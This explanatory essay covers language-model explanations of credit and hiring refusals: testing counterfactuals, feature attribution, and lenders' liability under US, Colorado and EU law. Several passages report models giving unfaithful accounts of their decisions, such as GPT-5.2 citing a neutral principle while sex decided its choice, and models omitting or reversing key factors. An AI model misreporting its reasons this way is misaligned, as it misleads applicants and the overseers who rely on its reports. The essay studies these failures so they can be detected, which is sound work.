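People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when asked. An applicant's name might likewise influence a loan officer who sincerely cites the applicant's debts.

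It would therefore be unfair to reject a model's explanation just because the model can be wrong about what caused its decision. But the comparison with human officers does not excuse the lender, because the duty to give accurate reasons covers officers' decisions as well. Hidden influences are also easier to detect in a model. A lender can give a model the same application under two names in separate conversations, whereas an officer who has seen an application cannot forget it and judge it afresh under another name. The lender so has less excuse for missing these influences in a model. One model may also decide thousands of applications and repeat the same error in each.

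### Average accuracy and the individual letter

The best evidence for self-explanations is that they help observers predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they raised prediction accuracy by 3.8–10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when the second case differed from the first in race, sex or age, which is some evidence that models don't specifically hide their use of these characteristics. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related test with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

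The results behind these averages vary widely. Explanations delivered 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so its decision depended on sex even though its explanation sounded like a neutral principle.

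Pawar and colleagues found that, across all the clients, the facts models named most often tended to be the ones that most affected their choices, with a correlation of 0.90. Yet in 57.6% of individual responses, the model left out a fact that had more influence than one it named. A client who read only her own explanation would therefore often miss something important, even though someone studying the whole system could learn a lot from its explanations.

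Averages are particularly bad at revealing discrimination. Suppose religion decides four refusals in every hundred, and the model never mentions it. Its explanations correctly leave religion out of the other 96 and may help predict those decisions, but they omit the deciding factor for the four people who have grounds to complain.

Mayne and colleagues accept that an average measure may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. The worst case matters for refusal letters because Regulation B requires accurate reasons in each notice. On current evidence, a model's own account does not meet that standard without further testing. A lender can still use the account to help choose which factors to test, as long as it also tests protected characteristics missing from the account.

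## Checking a counterfactual before it goes into a notice

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be accurate but does not restrict who may draft them. If a clerk or a language model suggests that lower debt payments would have changed the decision, the truth of that suggestion doesn't depend on who made it. The lender can test it by submitting the altered application to its decision model, and an approval is good evidence that the suggestion is true. This is the strongest argument for allowing a language model's counterfactuals in refusal letters. Language models often fail when asked for small changes that would alter a decision, but one rerun catches a wrong suggestion before it reaches the applicant.

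The same argument applies under Colorado's rules and the GDPR, which also require a description of what the system did. A record of the test helps a European lender prove its case. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive is a partial exception because an employee has to take responsibility for the explanation.

### A testing procedure

A reasonable procedure extends the fresh-conversation test that Mayne and colleagues used:

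1. Fix the model version, its settings, its instructions and the original application.
2. Collect candidate changes from the model, and also from a search program or a standard list of facts.
3. Set aside changes the applicant cannot make.
4. Submit each remaining candidate in a new conversation, several times if the output varies.
5. Shrink each successful change until it fails, and keep the smallest one that passed.
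6. Record every version, input and output, including the failures.

A lender that rents its model should run the test soon after the decision, because the developer may later withdraw the version it used. The altered application also has to go through the whole decision process, including any fixed rules outside the model.

Some of the changes set aside in step 3 are still worth testing, even though they are useless as advice. If a different name or postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the lender's compliance staff need to know.

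Suppose a language model decides the application in the worked example and happens to follow the same formula. The lender asks it what would have changed the result, and its answer is debt payments of $1,150.

| Monthly payments tested | Result | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,150 | Refused | Try a larger cut |
| $1,100 | Approved | Try the midpoint, $1,125 |
| $1,125 | Refused | Stop and keep $1,100 |

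The boundary therefore lies between $1,100 and $1,125. Each further run at the midpoint would halve the gap, but a $25 range is probably precise enough for a letter.

This search assumes that lower payments never hurt the applicant. That is true of the formula, but a language model might treat unusually low payments as a sign of missing information. The lender should also test some lower figures before writing "$1,100 or less".

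### How many runs are enough

If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one run is enough to tell whether that exact application passes. But many language models generate text partly at random, so the same application can pass on one run and fail on the next.

Suppose the altered application has an unknown probability *p* of failing on any run. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the lender would see *n* successes and no failures less than 5% of the time. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

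| Runs, all successful | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Under 26% |
| 60 | Under 5% |
| 300 | Under 1% |

The table gives the exact figure for ten runs because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few. A single failure noticeably weakens the result. With one failure in 60 runs, the lender can only say that the failure rate is below about 8%.

The formula assumes the runs are independent. If the lender switches off the randomness, 300 identical runs may provide little more information than one. The lender would learn more by varying details that should not matter, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the facts. This matters especially for minimal counterfactuals, because decisions near the boundary can change with the wording. If $1,100 passes in 80% of runs and $1,075 passes in all 300, the letter should say $1,075.

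The lender should also rerun the original application several times. If the model approves it unchanged 30% of the time, the refusal was partly due to chance, and attributing it to the applicant's debts in the letter would be misleading.

Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that an unreliable one will pass by luck. A change that really fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 runs in a row. If the lender tests 20 such changes, there is a 61% chance that at least one passes all 60 runs. The lender should therefore choose the figure first and then confirm it with a new batch of runs.

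These calculations apply to one applicant's letter. A lender could estimate how many of its letters are false by testing a random sample. If all the counterfactuals in 300 randomly chosen letters are true, the share of all its letters that are false is likely below about 1%.

### What a successful test does not establish

The test shows that a change would have altered the decision, but it does not rank the factors behind the refusal. The lender still has to find the principal reason separately, however many runs the counterfactual passes.

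The test also cannot reproduce a person's judgement. If a loan officer decides with the help of a model's recommendation, a rerun shows only whether the recommendation would have changed. A colleague asked to judge the altered file might decide differently from the officer. Unless officers nearly always follow the model, the letter should rely on the reasons the officer recorded when she decided.

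### Choosing among true explanations

A lender can test counterfactuals properly and still mislead people by reporting only some of the results. For example, it might tell an applicant that a change in debt payments would have changed the decision, but omit that a different postcode would have changed it too.

When several explanations fit the same decision, the company that provides them can choose one that is difficult to contest. Checking each sentence for accuracy does not help, because the problem is what the company left out. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on this problem by Bordt and colleagues, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

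There is some evidence that lenders have plenty of counterfactuals to choose from. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a study by the research non-profit FinRegLab, in which companies that sell explanation software suggested how refused applicants could get approved within a year. For a simple statistical model, the suggested changes worked for 80% of applicants on average. Any two companies typically gave completely different suggestions to 62% of applicants. Since most of the suggestions worked, many applicants must have had at least two very different ways to get approved.

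A lender can also leave out something important by accident. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model that used 17 inputs, including the lender's own grade for each loan. A past default ranked sixteenth in importance, apparently because the grade already reflected it. Pratama and Tseng warn that a notice omitting past defaults could be accurate about the model but misleading about the decision. A counterfactual test could also miss the default's influence if the lender deleted the default from the file but kept the old grade, because the score would hardly change. The lender would have to recalculate the grade without the default.

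The best protection is probably to set the rule for selecting counterfactuals before seeing any results. For example, a lender could use the commentary's method to choose the reasons, then offer the easiest change as separate advice. It should also keep a record of the counterfactuals that changed the result but were not used. An auditor could then see if a different postcode had changed the result in 200 files but no letter mentioned postcodes.

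### Reason codes from feature attribution

Lenders that use conventional models can instead calculate how much each fact contributed to the score and translate the largest negative contributions into standard phrases called reason codes. A common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies a version of them to credit refusals. According to Shanklin and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

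The calculation starts with an accepted applicant for comparison. It replaces that person's facts with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how the score changes at each step. It then repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. The order doesn't matter for the formula in the worked example. Comparing the refused applicant with the average applicant who just passes gives each fact the same points as the commentary's method does.

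The order in which the calculation changes the facts matters when two facts count against someone only together, as in the earlier example of a short credit history and high use of credit. Whichever fact is changed second triggers the whole deduction, so averaging over the orders splits the deduction equally between them. A Shapley value therefore does not predict what changing one fact would achieve.

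Blattner and colleagues tested attribution tools on 3,000 refused credit card applicants. Each tool named the four facts that counted most against each person. The researchers then ran two checks:

- They found another applicant who was as similar as possible on those four facts. If the model accepted that applicant, other facts must have mattered too.
- They improved the four facts, within the range seen in the data, and counted how many refused applicants the model now approved.

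These are the averages for complex models with hundreds of inputs:

| How the four facts were chosen | Similar applicants accepted | Refused applicants approved after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest adverse Shapley values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME, which fits a simple formula around each case | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

Tools that picked the largest adverse Shapley values identified facts that mattered, since the model refused 96% of the similar applicants. LIME was only slightly better than chance on these models. But even with the best method, improving all four facts seldom led to approval, because each fact has little weight in a model that uses hundreds and some applicants were far from passing. A lender should therefore test any advice it bases on reason codes, even accurate ones. For about a third of applicants, the reasons a company gave and the route to approval it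 suggested had no facts in common.

The tools' results also differed. On the complex models, two tools based on Shapley values had only 1.3 of their four facts in common on average, compared with 2.4 on the simple statistical model. Some of the differences were in detail, such as whether a tool listed 30-day or 60-day late payments. Grouping the facts into broader categories raised the overlap on the complex models to 1.8.

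The study could compare the tools only with one another and with chance, because it had no list of the true reasons to check against. It tested the facts the tools selected, not the finished wording of a notice. All the models were conventional, so the results do not show how well attribution works on a language model.

More recent work suggests that the leading reason for a refusal depends heavily on the choice of comparison applicants. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to that applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors mattered much less, since it gave the same leading reason as the true formula behind the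 simulation for 93% of applicants.

In the most extreme case, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. Late payments were the main reason when she was compared with random applicants, who used just as much credit but had fewer late payments. The main reason changed to credit use when she was compared with similar applicants, who had also paid late but used only 27% of their credit. Both calculations were correct, so a lender could choose the comparison group that gave the reason it preferred, as easily as it could pick a convenient counterfactual. This is another reason to fix the method in advance. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing people with applicants close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why someone fell short.

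Attribution is possible for a language model, but it takes far more runs than finding and confirming one counterfactual. With six groups of facts, Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 evaluations for each comparison applicant, or about 3,200 for 50 applicants. A conventional model can do that easily, but a language model would have to read about 3,200 altered applications for every refusal, and several times as many if its answers varied.

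### A scorecard fed by a language model

A lender could avoid most of these difficulties by using a language model only to extract facts. The model would read payslips and bank statements and fill in a form with facts such as an income of $48,000, one year in the job and debt payments of $1,200. A fixed formula would then make the decision, and a program could calculate the reasons and counterfactuals exactly.

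A conventional scorecard gives each fact a fixed number of points. As Sudjianto and Burakov describe, someone using 85% of her available credit gets the same points for that whether she has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. This makes the score easy to explain, but the scorecard may miss important combinations of facts.

A simpler model can be considerably less accurate. Pratama and Tseng tested several models on 6,517 loans, of which 1,422 had defaulted. Logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards, missed 473 defaults and wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, missed 370 and wrongly flagged 44. This is one public dataset, and a carefully built scorecard would probably do better than their basic version. But a lender that chose logistic regression for these loans would refuse many more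 people who would have repaid, even though it could explain those refusals well.

No published study appears to have evaluated a credit scorecard that relies on facts extracted by a language model. The main danger is that the formula would give exact reasons for a decision based on incorrect facts. If the model overlooked a page showing that the applicant had been in her job for three years, rerunning the formula would not reveal the mistake, because it would use the same extracted facts. The lender should list those facts in the letter, where the applicant could easily spot the mistake.

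The lender also has to limit the form to facts that someone could check against a document. If the lender asked the language model to rate "career stability" from 1 to 5, the model would again be making part of the decision, and the lender would have to explain that rating.

### A language model that only rewords reasons

Alternatively, the lender can find and test the reasons with other software and use a language model only to write the letter. The evidence for this design is much stronger than the evidence for letting the model work out the reasons.

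Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, compared the two approaches using GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained two credit models on about 39,000 loans with 24 facts each. When given the ranking of a borrower's facts and asked to reproduce it, the language models made only one mistake in 3,000 outputs. Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of a fact about late payments, which would have made a notice false.

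Without the ranking, the language models had to name the four most important facts themselves. On average, 6–23% of their choices were correct, depending on the language model and the credit model. Picking four of the 24 facts at random would get about 17% right. Giving the language models two worked examples raised the range to 18–52%. They apparently relied on general ideas about lending, which are a poor guide to what a particular credit model did.

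However, writing a letter is harder for a language model than copying a list. Pratama and Tseng gave phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the main factors behind one prediction, with a plus or minus sign for each. The borrower earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Phi-2 got three of the four claims that Pratama and Tseng could check backwards. It wrote that his age, income and reason for borrowing increased the risk, although according to the figures all three reduced it. It also never mentioned the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect.

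This was a single case with a weak model, so it does not give an error rate. But *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found the same kind of mistake in newer models. On German loan data, 43% of the errors about whether a fact helped or hurt the applicant involved three facts that sound bad but had helped, such as having no checking account. In a third of the cases about student performance, all three leading factors favoured the student even though the predicted outcome was bad. In those cases, two Mistral models wrongly presented favourable factors as risks. More expensive models generally made fewer mistakes.

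A refusal letter is particularly likely to cause this problem, because the language model knows the outcome and tries to write a story that fits it. The lender can reduce the risk by giving it only the tested reasons and leaving out the rest of the file. It can then check the draft. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks:

- Every factor in the letter appears on the list the model received.
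- Each factor has the right direction.
- The most important factor is in the letter.

They would have caught all the errors in the phi-2 letter. A lender should also check that any numbers match, since "$1,100" and "$1,000" are both plausible in a sentence about debt payments.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) divides this work among several language model agents. One writes the text, another extracts its claims and compares them with the original figures, and a third explains what to correct. This could catch many errors, but the checking agent can also make mistakes, so a lender would still need to measure how many false letters pass the check.

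If a draft fails the checks, Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a fixed template instead. For a short notice, the lender could reasonably use the template from the start. "Principal reason: length of employment" is clear, and a program can insert it without any risk of reversing its meaning. A language model is more useful when the applicant writes back with a question. If she asks whether a smaller loan would have been approved, the answer is a new counterfactual, which the lender has to test before replying.

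## Who is liable when the stated counterfactual is false

Testing catches many false counterfactuals, but a few will get through, and some firms will send a model's answers untested. A letter to the applicant from the worked example could fail in three ways:

- Bad advice. The lender writes that debt payments of $1,150 would have been enough, but it would still have refused her.
- A wrong reason. The lender gives her debts as the principal reason and adds that payments of $1,100 would have been enough. The figure is right, but the principal reason was her short time in the job.
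- Expired advice. The figure of $1,100 was right when the lender sent the letter. She cuts her payments, but the lender raises the pass mark before she reapplies and refuses her again.

Liability for these faults does not track the harm they do. A wrong reason is the clearest breach of US credit law, but it may do the applicant no harm. Expired advice can cost her money even if no one broke a rule. For bad advice, liability depends on how the lender presents the false figure. If the lender gives it as the reason for the decision, it breaks Regulation B. If the lender clearly labels it as separate advice, Regulation B may not apply, and the applicant would have to rely on the general law of false statements.

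### Damages under US credit law

The U.S. Code's *§ 1691d. Applicability of other laws* and the next section, § 1691e, set out what an applicant can recover from a lender that breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An individual applicant can claim actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. A lender that loses also pays the applicant's costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Applicants normally have five years to sue.

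The class limit makes mass errors fairly cheap for lenders. If a lender sends the same wrong reason to 10,000 people, a class action can win at most $50 per person in punitive damages. For a lender worth $20 million, the 1% limit lowers that maximum to $20. If all 10,000 people sued separately, the total could in theory reach $100 million, but few people would bring their own suit over a letter.

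Actual damages have no such limit, but the applicant has to show that the breach caused a loss. Suppose she receives the letter with the wrong reason and pays $150 to move some of her debt to a longer loan, which cuts her monthly payments to $1,100 but adds $200 in interest. She reapplies and the lender approves her. A correct letter would have told her that she hadn't been in her job long enough, and she might have waited six months and kept the $350. If she needed the loan at once, though, she would probably have refinanced anyway, so the breach would have caused no loss.

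Courts recognise other kinds of harm. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a lender had not adequately explained a refusal by ticking "credit references are insufficient" on a standard form. The court accepted that damages under the Act can include humiliation and injury to credit reputation. But anyone who sues in federal court must show concrete harm, and the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a breach of a statute is not enough on its own. An applicant who read the letter and did nothing might have to sue in state court instead.

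A court setting punitive damages must consider, among other factors, how often the lender broke the rules, how many people it affected and to what extent it acted intentionally. Some federal appeals courts have allowed punitive damages without proof of a loss when the lender recklessly disregarded the law. A lender would be exposed to punitive damages if its own tests had shown that most of its model's explanations were false and it kept sending them.

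The U.S. Code also protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if the CFPB later withdraws it. This is little help to a lender that relied on a model's account of itself, because no CFPB rule or interpretation appears to have approved that practice, and the CFPB's two withdrawn circulars on opaque models weighed against it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), a non-profit that supports consumer lawyers, argues that courts may still find the reasoning in withdrawn guidance persuasive. It also reports that the CFPB justified the withdrawal partly by saying it planned to do less enforcement and leave more to others. Private suits and state governments therefore matter more now.

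### Whether an invented reason is an inadvertent error

The lender's best defence is in the CFPB's Regulation B, *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*. A faulty notice "is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error", provided the lender corrects it as soon as possible after discovering the error. The commentary gives clerical mistakes, calculation errors, computer malfunctions and printing errors as examples, but excludes errors of legal judgment. Section 1002.2 defines the term more narrowly than those examples suggest. The error must be mechanical, electronic or clerical, and the lender must show that it was unintentional and happened despite procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid such errors".

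A lender whose model generated a false reason can reasonably argue that this was an electronic error. Nobody at the firm intended to mislead the applicant, and a computer produced the false statement. The commentary's list of examples of such errors is also open-ended. A model that outputs $1,150 when the correct answer is $1,100 has made a calculation error in the ordinary sense, and the regulation excuses the same mistake by a clerk.

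The opposing argument is that nothing malfunctioned. A language model asked to explain a refusal normally generates a plausible answer without checking it, so false answers are part of its ordinary output. When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would flip their decisions, only about a third of the answers on the income data were valid. A court would ask why a lender kept using a printer that spoiled two letters in every three, and it could ask the same about the model. The lender also decided that the model's account met the duty to give reasons, and if that was wrong, the mistake looks more like an error of legal judgment than a malfunction.

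The requirement to have procedures would probably decide most cases. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), the Supreme Court read almost the same words in the federal debt collection law to mean regular, orderly steps for avoiding mistakes. A lender that reruns every counterfactual and checks each draft letter against the results has such steps. If a database fault then attaches one applicant's results to another's letter, the defence fits well. Telling the model in its prompt to be accurate is a much weaker procedure, especially if nobody measured whether it worked.

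The case is harder when a lender's tests show that 1% of its letters are still false, so it knows that some applicants will receive a wrong reason but not which ones. The defence should probably survive if the lender did what it reasonably could and corrects each error it finds, since any large operation has a known error rate. If 30% were false, the lender could hardly call its procedures adequate. No published court decision appears to have applied the defence to a language model.

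The duty to correct could be demanding, because a lender that discovers its model has been generating false reasons has to find everyone who received one. To do that, it needs a record of the model version and output behind each notice. The defence covers faulty notices but not discrimination. If a false reason hid the effect of an applicant's ethnic name, the lender might be excused for the notice but still be liable for the refusal.

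### Earnest's denial notices

The closest enforcement case is Massachusetts's investigation of Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used conventional models to score applicants. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some facts that the models scored, such as the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the loan default rate at the school, and employees picked another reason when the real one was missing.

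Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. This model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and the application then went to an employee, who had to work out why the scoring model had refused it without being able to see the model's reasons. A language model asked to explain a refusal from the application alone is in much the same position. The state alleged that the resulting notices broke federal credit law and that sending them deceived consumers, in violation of state law.

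Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The payment settled every allegation at once, so it doesn't show how much false notices alone would cost a lender. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives more prominence to the discrimination claims, including one that Earnest had automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status. The attorney general decides whether any of the money goes to borrowers.

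The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models for credit decisions and to be able to validate each reason on every individual notice. Earnest must also document its algorithmic decisions and keep the records for four years. Neither an average accuracy figure nor a model's untested explanation would satisfy the requirement for individual notices. The settlement binds only Earnest, but other lenders can read it as a sign of what a state regulator expects.

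An attorney general can also bring cases that applicants would struggle to win. Under Massachusetts deception law, the state does not have to prove that any individual suffered a compensable injury, as the court noted in *Commonwealth v. Credit Acceptance Corporation*. A consumer suing under the same law must show an injury, and the minimum award is $25.

### Consumer reports, employers and insurers

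Applicants have weaker remedies for defective notices about consumer reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people sue over many breaches. For wilful breaches, *15 USC 1681n* allows actual damages or a sum between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and attorney's fees. In *Safeco*, the Supreme Court held that recklessness can count as wilful. But § 1681m(h)(8), which Congress added in 2003, excludes these remedies for the section that contains the duty to send adverse-action notices. Most courts have read this as barring private suits over all such notices, so an applicant can only complain to an agency.

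A different section requires an employer to send a copy of the report before rejecting someone, and applicants can still sue if the employer doesn't. A false counterfactual in the accompanying letter would not itself break this rule, provided the employer enclosed the report and the summary of rights.

An employer generally has no federal duty to give reasons for its decisions, but giving a false reason can still hurt it in court. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from the falsity of an employer's explanation if the worker has made out a basic case. The inference rests on the idea that people often lie to cover something up, so it is weaker when a language model wrote the explanation and nobody at the firm knew it was false. But an employer that drops the model's explanation and offers a new one at trial will seem to be changing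 its story.

For insurance, the remedy depends on the state. In California, someone whose insurer fails to give proper reasons for refusing cover can ask a court to order the insurer to comply, but the law requiring those reasons does not provide for damages.

### When an applicant acts on false advice

Suppose the lender's reasons are correct, but its separate advice is wrong. The applicant has two other routes. One is deception law. A false statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decisions, even if the company did not intend to mislead. Only the government can enforce the federal version, though most states let consumers sue under their own. The other route is a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The details vary by state, but she would generally have to prove that:

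1. the lender gave her false information in the course of its business
2. it failed to take reasonable care to get the information right
3. she relied on the information, and it was reasonable to do so
4. she lost money as a result.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, applied a similar test to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not give that discount after travel. Air Canada argued that he should have read the correct policy, which the chatbot's answer linked to, and that the airline was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

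The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

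The decision does not bind American courts, or even other Canadian ones, but its reasoning would apply easily to a refusal letter. A lender could hardly argue that its model is responsible for its own statements. It would also struggle to argue that the applicant should have known better, because she can't see the scoring system and has no web page to check. Her position is weaker than Moffatt's in one respect, because he was a paying customer and a lender could claim that it owed no duty of care to someone it had turned away. That claim is less convincing if the lender invited her to reapply.

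Proving that the advice was false may be the biggest obstacle. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could compare it with the published policy. The applicant has only a second refusal, which might have come from a changed pass mark or a new credit report. She would need the lender's records, and if the lender no longer has access to the old model, neither side may be able to rerun the case. Records of tests run before the letter went out would help the lender show that it took reasonable care.

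Even a successful claim may be worth little. US courts usually compensate for what someone lost by relying on a negligent statement, not for the benefit she hoped to gain. If she refinanced to get her payments down to $1,150, her loss is the fee and the extra interest, perhaps a few hundred dollars. If she used $2,000 of savings to repay a loan, she also owes $2,000 less, so she has lost little overall.

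The applicant might also claim that if the lender had given her the right figure, she would have cut her payments to $1,100 and got the loan. If she borrowed $10,000 elsewhere at 14% instead of 10%, she would pay about $400 more in the first year. But she would have to prove that she could have managed the larger cut and that the lender would then have approved her, and some courts would treat the better loan as a lost benefit. Advice from an employer could lead to larger losses. A rejected candidate might, for example, pay $3,000 for a management course that made no difference to the model's decision.

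Expired advice is the hardest to claim for, because the statement was true when the lender made it. "You would have been approved with payments of $1,100" describes a past decision and promises nothing about the next one. There are some exceptions:

- If the lender had already scheduled the higher pass mark when it sent the letter, the advice was misleading from the start.
- If she asks the lender before acting and an employee confirms the old figure, that is a new and false statement.
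- If the lender wrote "you will be approved", she may be able to enforce it as a promise, or at least recover what she spent in reliance on it.

A lender can reduce this risk by dating its advice and warning that its criteria may change. Such a warning would not excuse a figure that was already wrong when the lender gave it. It also would not excuse a wrong principal reason, because a lender can't disclaim its duty under Regulation B.

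### Claims against the vendor

The firm that sent the letter may not have built the model, so the applicant might want to sue the vendor as well. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of whether she can sue a vendor in hiring. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court allowed the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

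The applicants have won several preliminary rulings since then. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let other people join the age discrimination claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought shared evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. HR Dive reports that she later rejected an argument that a 2024 Supreme Court decision had undermined the applicants' age claims. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable.

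On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the applicants' request to represent nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, and that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also argues that the applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

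Workday's point about evidence shows why explanations matter in such cases, since most rejected applicants don't know whether a tool scored them. A disclosure describing the system's role in the decision, like the one Colorado will require, would help them find out.

The agency theory does not extend easily to false explanations. Workday may be liable under this theory because it did work that discrimination law regulates. But federal law places no general duty on employers to explain a rejection, so they have no such duty to delegate.

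Lenders have that duty because they are "creditors". The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* defines a creditor as someone who regularly extends, renews or arranges credit, or who takes over a loan and participates in the credit decision. A company that only rents out a language model does none of these things. Regulation B's somewhat broader definition includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions. That almost certainly excludes a vendor that only rewords a lender's reasons, but it might cover one whose recommendations lenders always follow, much as SCHUFA's scores counted as decisions in the EU.

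The lender may therefore have to pay the applicant and then try to recover the money from the vendor. Its chance of recovery depends mainly on their contract, which may include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Software contracts often limit the amount covered, for example to the fees paid in the past year. Suppose a lender pays $60,000 a year for a letter-writing model under such a limit, and false letters lead to a class award of $500,000. The lender would bear at least $440,000 plus its legal costs. A lender with bargaining power could ask for a higher limit, but it would do better to test the letters.

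### Enforcement in Colorado

Under the Act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. A rejected applicant can't sue under the Act over a disclosure that gave the wrong reason, but she keeps any claim she already had under other laws, such as one for negligent misrepresentation.

If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he must notify it and give it 60 days to do so before he sues. A company could cure a wrong reason by sending a corrected letter, as long as the applicant has not yet acted on the first one. If she has already paid for a management course, a corrected letter won't get her money back, and the attorney general might decide that no cure is possible. He also does not have to offer the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations. That exception could matter a great deal for language models,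 because a model that invents reasons will probably do so in many letters. The chance to cure ends in 2030.

The Act treats violations as deceptive trade practices, for which Colorado courts can impose penalties of up to $20,000 each. Penalties for a few hundred false letters could therefore far exceed the federal class limit on punitive damages. But the legislature budgeted for only 0.4 of a full-time post to implement the Act in its first year, so the attorney general will have to choose his cases carefully.

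The Act's rules on dividing fault concern discrimination, not false explanations. If an applicant proves that a decision broke Colorado's discrimination laws, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. A contract cannot make one of them cover damages for the other's discrimination, though either can buy insurance.

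None of this stops a Denver employer from asking its vendor to cover the cost of false explanations. But the two kinds of claim can overlap. If the employer's letter told a candidate she was rejected because of her experience when her name had changed the result, the developer could share liability for the discrimination, and the employer could have to answer to the attorney general for the letter.

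### Compensation in the EU and the UK

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. A false explanation would normally be a breach, since it does not describe the procedure the controller "actually applied". Advice that has since expired would not be a breach, because the explanation was accurate for the decision it described.

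A person claiming compensation under Article 82 has to prove the harm. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sought €1,000 because Austria's postal company had inferred his political sympathies without his consent. The CJEU held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The facts of *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) are closer to those of a refusal letter. A bank employee had sent a message about a man's job application to the wrong person, and the court accepted that feelings such as annoyance or fear can count as harm if the person proves them. An applicant misled about her refusal could make a similar claim, but the amount would probably be small because the court treats Article 82 as compensation, not punishment.

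Once an applicant proves a breach and resulting harm, the controller is liable unless it shows that it was not in any way responsible. In *juris* (2024), the CJEU held that a firm cannot escape liability merely by blaming a mistake by someone acting under its authority. A lender that chose a language model and wrote its instructions presumably could not escape liability merely by blaming the model either. An outside developer that only processes data for the lender is liable if it ignored the lender's lawful instructions or broke one of the GDPR's rules for processors.

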